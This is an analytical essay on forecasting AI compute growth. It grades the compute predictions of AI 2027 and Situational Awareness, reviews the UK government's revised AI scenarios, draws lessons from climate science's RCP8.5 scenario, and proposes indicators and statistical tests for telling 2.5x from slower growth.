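Even if the largest training run stopped growing, more organisations would become able to afford to train a model as capable as today's best. Suppose the training compute for such a model costs $600 million, roughly the estimate for Grok 4. If each year better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power, the cost falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, to about $10 million after three years.

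Slower compute growth at the leading labs would probably also slow this decline, because those labs discover many of the better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improved at half its usual rate, the same model would still cost only about $50 million after three years.

Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect slower diffusion. Since the biggest historical gains appeared only at large scale, developers with little compute benefited less than the standard figures imply. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's estimates that gains were 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. At 1.5x, the cost would be about $80 million after three years, still within reach of many companies and most governments.

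People can also get a capability without training a model, by downloading a published one or stealing the weights of a secret one. They then pay only to run it, and that cost falls as chips improve. A slowdown at the frontier would give followers time to catch up by learning from the leaders' models and methods, as Chinese labs do. Defenders would also get cheaper tools, for example to find weaknesses in their own software. But a government that can now monitor a few large labs would have to monitor many more developers.

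### When a delay helps

The effect of a slowdown on risk depends on whether people use the extra time to make AI safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the arrival of superhuman AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe with today's safety methods, that each year of serious safety work removes a tenth of that risk, and that misuse of existing systems adds half a percentage point a year. After a two-year delay, the total risk would be about 17% if the work gets done and 21% if it doesn't.

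How people use a delay depends partly on its cause. In a memory chip shortage, safety researchers would keep their jobs and much of their compute, but if funding collapsed, many would probably lose both. In either case, governments might also conclude that the danger has passed and postpone laws and testing programmes they would otherwise have hurried to complete.

The timing of the delay also matters. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that slower compute growth would add little time before the next milestones, but much more between those and the most advanced ones. Researchers could use that later period to study systems capable enough to show how control fails, while people could still correct the failures. A software-driven acceleration would shorten this period most. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden increases in capability would leave less time for technical and social safeguards.

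In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz writes that Christiano wants labs to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Such a pause would last as long as the safety work required, whereas a chip shortage could end before that work was finished, because it ends when new factories open.

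## When a growth assumption should be revised

A central forecast should be revised more readily than a demanding test case. Someone who expects compute to grow 2.5x a year should adjust that figure whenever good evidence arrives, even if only slightly. A planner who tests a policy against growth of 4x a year can keep doing so after a year of slower growth. The test case needs changing only when growth that fast is no longer possible, or when actual growth has reached that rate and the test is no longer demanding.

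AI 2027 and scenarios published by British government planners and climate scientists have all had to be reassessed, and the problem was different in each case.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project could grade AI 2027 because the scenario included many dated numerical predictions. For each one, the group estimated a pace multiplier, which is the actual pace divided by the predicted pace, so 0.5x means half as fast as predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published in April 2025. The scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that level in October. The rise took six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

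Small choices in how a forecast is graded can change the result a lot. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project counted 74.5% as the best actual score, from Claude Opus 4.1. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), credited the same model with 80%. The gain in percentage points was therefore either about a fifth or about three fifths of what the scenario predicted, depending on which score is used. The AI Futures Project had also published a graph of METR's time horizons that contained an error. Progress was at 0.66x the pace of the line on that graph, but at 1.04x the pace of the line the project's model actually produced.

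The starting value matters too. By one grade, AI's contribution to research grew at only 17% of the predicted pace. A grader explained in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. Taken individually, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Because compute was not its main source of uncertainty, the group preferred to average within each category first, which gave compute less weight and produced 58–66%, or roughly 65% overall. That method is reasonable for a forecast of AI progress, but the 65% figure is a poor guide to compute growth, which was mostly on pace.

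The possible exception was the largest training run. In the scenario, the leading lab trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and then opens data centers that can train one with 10²⁸. Grok 4, the largest known run, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training a model with 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days would take roughly 3.3 million H100 equivalents, three times the planned size of Colossus 2.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70–90%, with 75% as their working figure. They had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and they left out the largest Chinese company's compute budget because they had too little data. Some of the rise from 65% may therefore come from the change in which predictions they graded. Similarly, the estimate of chip sales growth fell from 3.3x to 2.5x because the starting date of the fit changed.

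Kokotajlo writes down a detailed scenario, later grades how fast events are following it, and lengthens or shortens the remaining time in his forecast to match. At 75% of the scenario's pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Uncertainty in the grade therefore makes the forecast uncertain by at least half a year. The compute figures in the group's own forecasting model also lag behind events. In August they were still from the previous December, although Halstead had since come to expect higher capital spending.

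### AI 2027's chip forecast against the world's stock

AI 2027's supply forecast can be checked against estimates of chip sales. The scenario puts the world's stock at 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and that the total grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, to about 33 million. The scenario's path was at about 27 million by then. From 33 million, growth of 2.1x a year would be enough to reach 100 million by the end of 2027.

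Even counting only the 12 to 16 million H100e that were probably in service at the end of 2025, supply was close to schedule.

Someone who checked electricity instead would have thought growth was far ahead of the forecast, because the forecast assumed too little power per chip. It put AI data centers at 15 GW in 2025, about half the power they had by the end of that year.

The world's stock of AI chips would reach 137 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027 if yearly additions kept growing 2.5x, and about 90 million in the slow case for chip factories. The 100 million in AI 2027 lies between these projections, so it is now an ordinary forecast, although the scenario is still widely read as extreme. Planners who want a demanding case for chip supply in 2027 need a higher number.

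### Grading *Situational Awareness*

Judging the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay requires deciding how far reality may stray from a trend before it counts as a miss. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's predictions: three are on track, one is wrong, two are open and two are too early to judge. Capital spending exceeded the essay's forecast. The essay's growth rate for training compute, half an order of magnitude (3.2x) a year, also counts as on track.

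The evidence for the compute grade is a June 2025 audit in which individual models fell up to half an order of magnitude, or one year's growth, above or below the trend line. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, the trend reaches about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in November 2026, nearly three times Grok 4's training compute. With that tolerance, Grok 4 stays close enough to the line until about the end of 2026, so the record for training compute could go unbroken for a year and a half and still count as on trend.

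The scorecard has a better rule for its one wrong prediction, that open models would fall behind. Under this rule, the question is reopened if the gap between open and closed models exceeds about 18 months for two generations in a row. A rule for compute could be as specific, for example by naming the size of training run that someone must document by a given date.

Scorecards also go out of date quickly. This one put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $19–20 billion in the spring of 2026 and judged AI revenue to be well behind the essay's sketch of $100 billion. Anthropic's prospectus later showed second-quarter revenue equivalent to about $46 billion a year, which narrows the gap. The scorecard also notes a more general bias, that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade. Compute predictions are among the most concrete, so a good record on them can make a whole scenario look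 better supported than it is.

### The British update

The Government Office for Science made its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. Over those three years, the largest known training run grew about 25-fold. The office says it replaced the scenarios because AI capabilities had advanced dramatically, investment and adoption had grown, and the geopolitical landscape had changed.

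An annex compares the old and new sets:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI no longer clearly disappoints, because companies find new uses for existing systems |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability score cut from 3 to 1, so that progress slows |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Augmented Growth | A new scenario with capable, safer AI that has not replaced most workers |
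| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption score raised from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety score cut from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1 |

The office raised its lowest case because a future in which AI simply disappoints was no longer believable. It may soon have to raise it again. In the new slow scenarios, AI systems in 2030 complete software tasks that take an experienced person days. METR's figure for February 2026 was already 12 hours, though only at a 50% success rate. One more doubling would bring it to 24 hours, or three working days.

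The other changes mostly make the scenarios more distinct or more coherent. For instance, widespread job losses require widespread adoption, so the office raised the adoption score. None of the listed changes revises a compute growth rate, since the scenarios never had one. The office moved constraints such as compute into the same category as capability because the two are closely linked.

One compute figure in the new edition looks out of date. The edition says that the performance of leading computing clusters doubles every ten months and that by 2028 they could be up to 20 times as powerful as "today's". At that rate, performance would grow only 8x from June 2026 to the end of 2028. A 20-fold increase by then fits a starting date in the spring of 2025. Updating a scenario therefore requires recalculating every figure measured from the present.

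### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate research has the longest experience with a high-end scenario that readers took for a forecast. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains that modellers run a handful of scenarios spanning a plausible range because nobody knows how emissions will develop. RCP8.5 was the highest of four pathways that researchers drew up around 2010, and it is named for its 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating of the Earth in 2100.

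The researchers planned to add matching descriptions of population, economic growth and technology, which would have shown what emissions to expect without climate policy. According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, this work took much longer than expected, and the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, published its next major report without it. Moss and colleagues had warned against treating RCP8.5 as the no-policy baseline for the other three pathways, because its assumptions about society and technology differed from those of the other three. Many people did so anyway and called it "business as usual".

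Critics made two separate arguments. The first was that the world could not follow the pathway. *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, by Liebreich, cites a 2017 paper by Ritchie and Dowlatabadi which found too little recoverable coal. If that is right, RCP8.5 is unsuitable even as a test case. The second was that RCP8.5 should not be labelled "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters called that label misleading in a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, and the title of their paper the same year, *RCP8.5 is a problematic scenario for near-term emissions* (Hausfather and Peters, 2020), extends the criticism to the next few decades. This second argument rules out RCP8.5 as a central forecast but not as a way to test plans.

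The dispute lasted partly because people were asking different questions. In *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021), PCIC looked for the scenario that best matched current policies without much further action. Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow* (2020), was more interested in which range of scenarios researchers should explore, and thought they needed to reassess that range every few years. He was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but did not think this alone would change much.

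The newest set of scenarios, for the next round of coordinated climate modelling, omits the old high pathway. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judge that emissions that high "have become implausible" because renewable energy got cheaper, governments adopted climate policies and recent emissions grew more slowly. They designed their new High scenario to be "as high as plausible", where plausible means having a non-negligible likelihood. They gave none of the scenarios a probability because the methods for doing so rely on judgements that many researchers do not share. They also revised the low end because actual emissions had already diverged from many of the older low pathways.

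*CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7* points out that the new set of scenarios has no baseline. It has a medium scenario tied to current policy, with around 2.9°C of warming, and others with less or more climate action. Even Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, describes the new High scenario as exploratory, not as a reference case. Compute scenarios could adopt the same design, with a middle case tied to current orders and factory plans and a high case tied to the fastest growth that factories could plausibly allow.

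Many people still took the revision as an admission of error. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that a United Nations committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Gavin Schmidt replies in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that each new round of modelling gets new scenarios and that this one was "totally normal". A planner who expects to revise a compute assumption can avoid some of this misunderstanding by announcing the date and conditions of the next review along with the scenario.

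Retiring the highest pathway also did not rule out the worst outcomes. WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate responds to emissions. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, says in *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026) that the upper bound of the national scenarios from KNMI, the country's meteorological institute, remains possible, and it sees no reason yet to replace them. It is similarly uncertain how much AI capability a given amount of compute produces. If limits on factories made 4x growth impossible, an early catastrophe would become less likely, but planners could not rule it out.

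The timetable for updating climate scenarios would be too slow for compute. The previous round took from 2015 to 2020, and by the time the climate models had run, several years of the projections were already in the past. After five years, compute growing 4x a year would be about 10 times larger than compute growing 2.5x a year.

### How quickly data can decide between 4x and 2.5x

Suppose the world's stock starts at a known 20 million H100e. A year later it is 50 million if it grows 2.5x and 80 million if it grows 4x. After two years the figures are 125 million and 320 million. Suppose also that analysts can measure the stock to within a factor of 1.5, meaning that about two thirds of their estimates fall that close to the truth. If their reading after n years lies exactly on the 2.5x path, it favours 2.5x over 4x by odds of

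exp[n² × (ln 1.6)² / (2 × (ln 1.5)²)] to 1

where 1.6 is 4 divided by 2.5. The gap between the paths widens every year while the measurement error stays the same, so the odds rise quickly. The last column gives the chance that measurement error alone puts the reading closer to the 4x path when growth is really 2.5x.

| Years of data | Odds for 2.5x from a reading on that path | Chance of a misleading reading |
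|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 15 to 1 | 12% |
| 3 | over 400 to 1 | 4% |

Two years of data therefore provide fairly strong evidence about the growth rate, while one year provides little. If the starting stock is as uncertain as the later measurement, the odds after two years are only about 4 to 1. But an error that inflates every year's count by the same percentage does not affect the growth rate.

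Measurement quality matters as much as waiting time. Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's quarterly sales have 90% intervals of less than 20% either way. With a typical error of 20%, one year of data would give odds of about 28 to 1. Estimates of the largest training runs can be off by a factor of 3, and if that is also a 90% interval, even three years of data give odds of only about 9 to 1.

These odds also show why a forecast and a test case should be revised at different times. In the earlier illustration, fast growth had a 20% chance but accounted for about 70% of the expected harm. If 4x is the fast rate and the stock follows the 2.5x path, the probability of fast growth falls to 11% after one year and below 2% after two. Its share of the expected harm falls to 56% and then to about 15%. A forecaster should therefore lower the estimate after the first year, but a planner has good reason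 to keep testing against 4x for another year and could then move to a milder high case such as 3x.

The calculation compares only two growth rates, and both could be wrong. If the stock grew 1.6x a year, the evidence for 2.5x over 4x would be even stronger, so the comparison should also include a slower path.

### What to watch

The table separates the recent trend, in which yearly additions of compute grow 2.5x, from the slow case for chip factories, in which they grow 1.6x. The dividing line is 2x, their midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The other figures follow from it, assuming that a dollar buys 30–45% more compute each year, that efficiency improves 30–40%, and that each H100e comes with a fifth less memory than before.

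| Indicator | How often it appears | Counts for 2.5x | Counts for slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex guidance | Every quarter | Next year's spending up 70% or more | Up less than 40% |
| Chip sales, in H100e | Estimates every quarter | 2.5x or more in a year | Less than 2x |
| High-bandwidth memory shipped, in gigabytes | Partial figures every quarter | 2x or more in a year | Less than 1.6x |
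| AI power switched on during the year | When sites open | At least 1.8x the previous year's | Less than 1.4x |
| Largest known training run | Irregularly, last in July 2025 | Over 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2027 | A developer documents that its largest run was below 2 × 10²⁷ |

Capex guidance changes first, because companies announce spending before they order chips, and new power capacity changes last. The indicators can therefore give conflicting signals for a year or more, as they do now. Chip sales are still growing 2.5x, but the $1 trillion of capex that Fitzgerald thinks likely for 2027 is only 37% more than in 2026, just inside the range for slower growth.

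But early estimates can be too low. S&P Global (2026) notes that analysts in 2023 kept raising their forecasts of Nvidia's data center revenue for the next two years. A central forecast should give the 2027 guidance some weight now, and more if that guidance is still near $1 trillion when the companies report full-year results.

### False alarms

Quarterly capital spending can fall short of expectations for reasons unrelated to demand. LionTree's *LT Weekly* (2026) describes a large buyer, apparently Meta, that spent less than analysts expected in the second quarter of 2026. But the company raised the low end of its guidance for the year and was still trying to get as much capacity as it could in a tight market. Someone watching only the quarterly figure would have seen a slowdown.

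Growth in chip sales also dips between generations, as Nvidia's did before Blackwell arrived. Other makers have changeovers too. AMD was due to start shipping its Helios system in the third quarter of 2026, with new chip generations to follow in 2027 and 2028, according to S&P Global. Two weak quarters after new chips have started shipping in volume are therefore much better evidence of a lasting slowdown than one weak quarter just before a changeover.

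Rising memory revenue can wrongly suggest that memory supply isn't limiting compute growth. S&P Global reports that between March and August 2026, analysts raised their estimates of Micron's DRAM revenue for the 2027 financial year by 50%. They raised their estimates of gross profit by even more, which reflects higher prices. A shortage can increase revenue and profit in this way without much growth in supply, so the number of gigabytes shipped is a better measure.

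The largest known run can overstate or understate growth. A lab may set a new record only by training for longer, and a long period without a new record may mean only that labs have stopped publishing the figures. If outsiders had an even chance of learning about a record run within a year, a year without news would be only twice as likely if no such run had happened as if one had. If they would learn of just one run in five, it would be only 1.25 times as likely, and the silence since Grok 4 should hardly change anyone's forecast.
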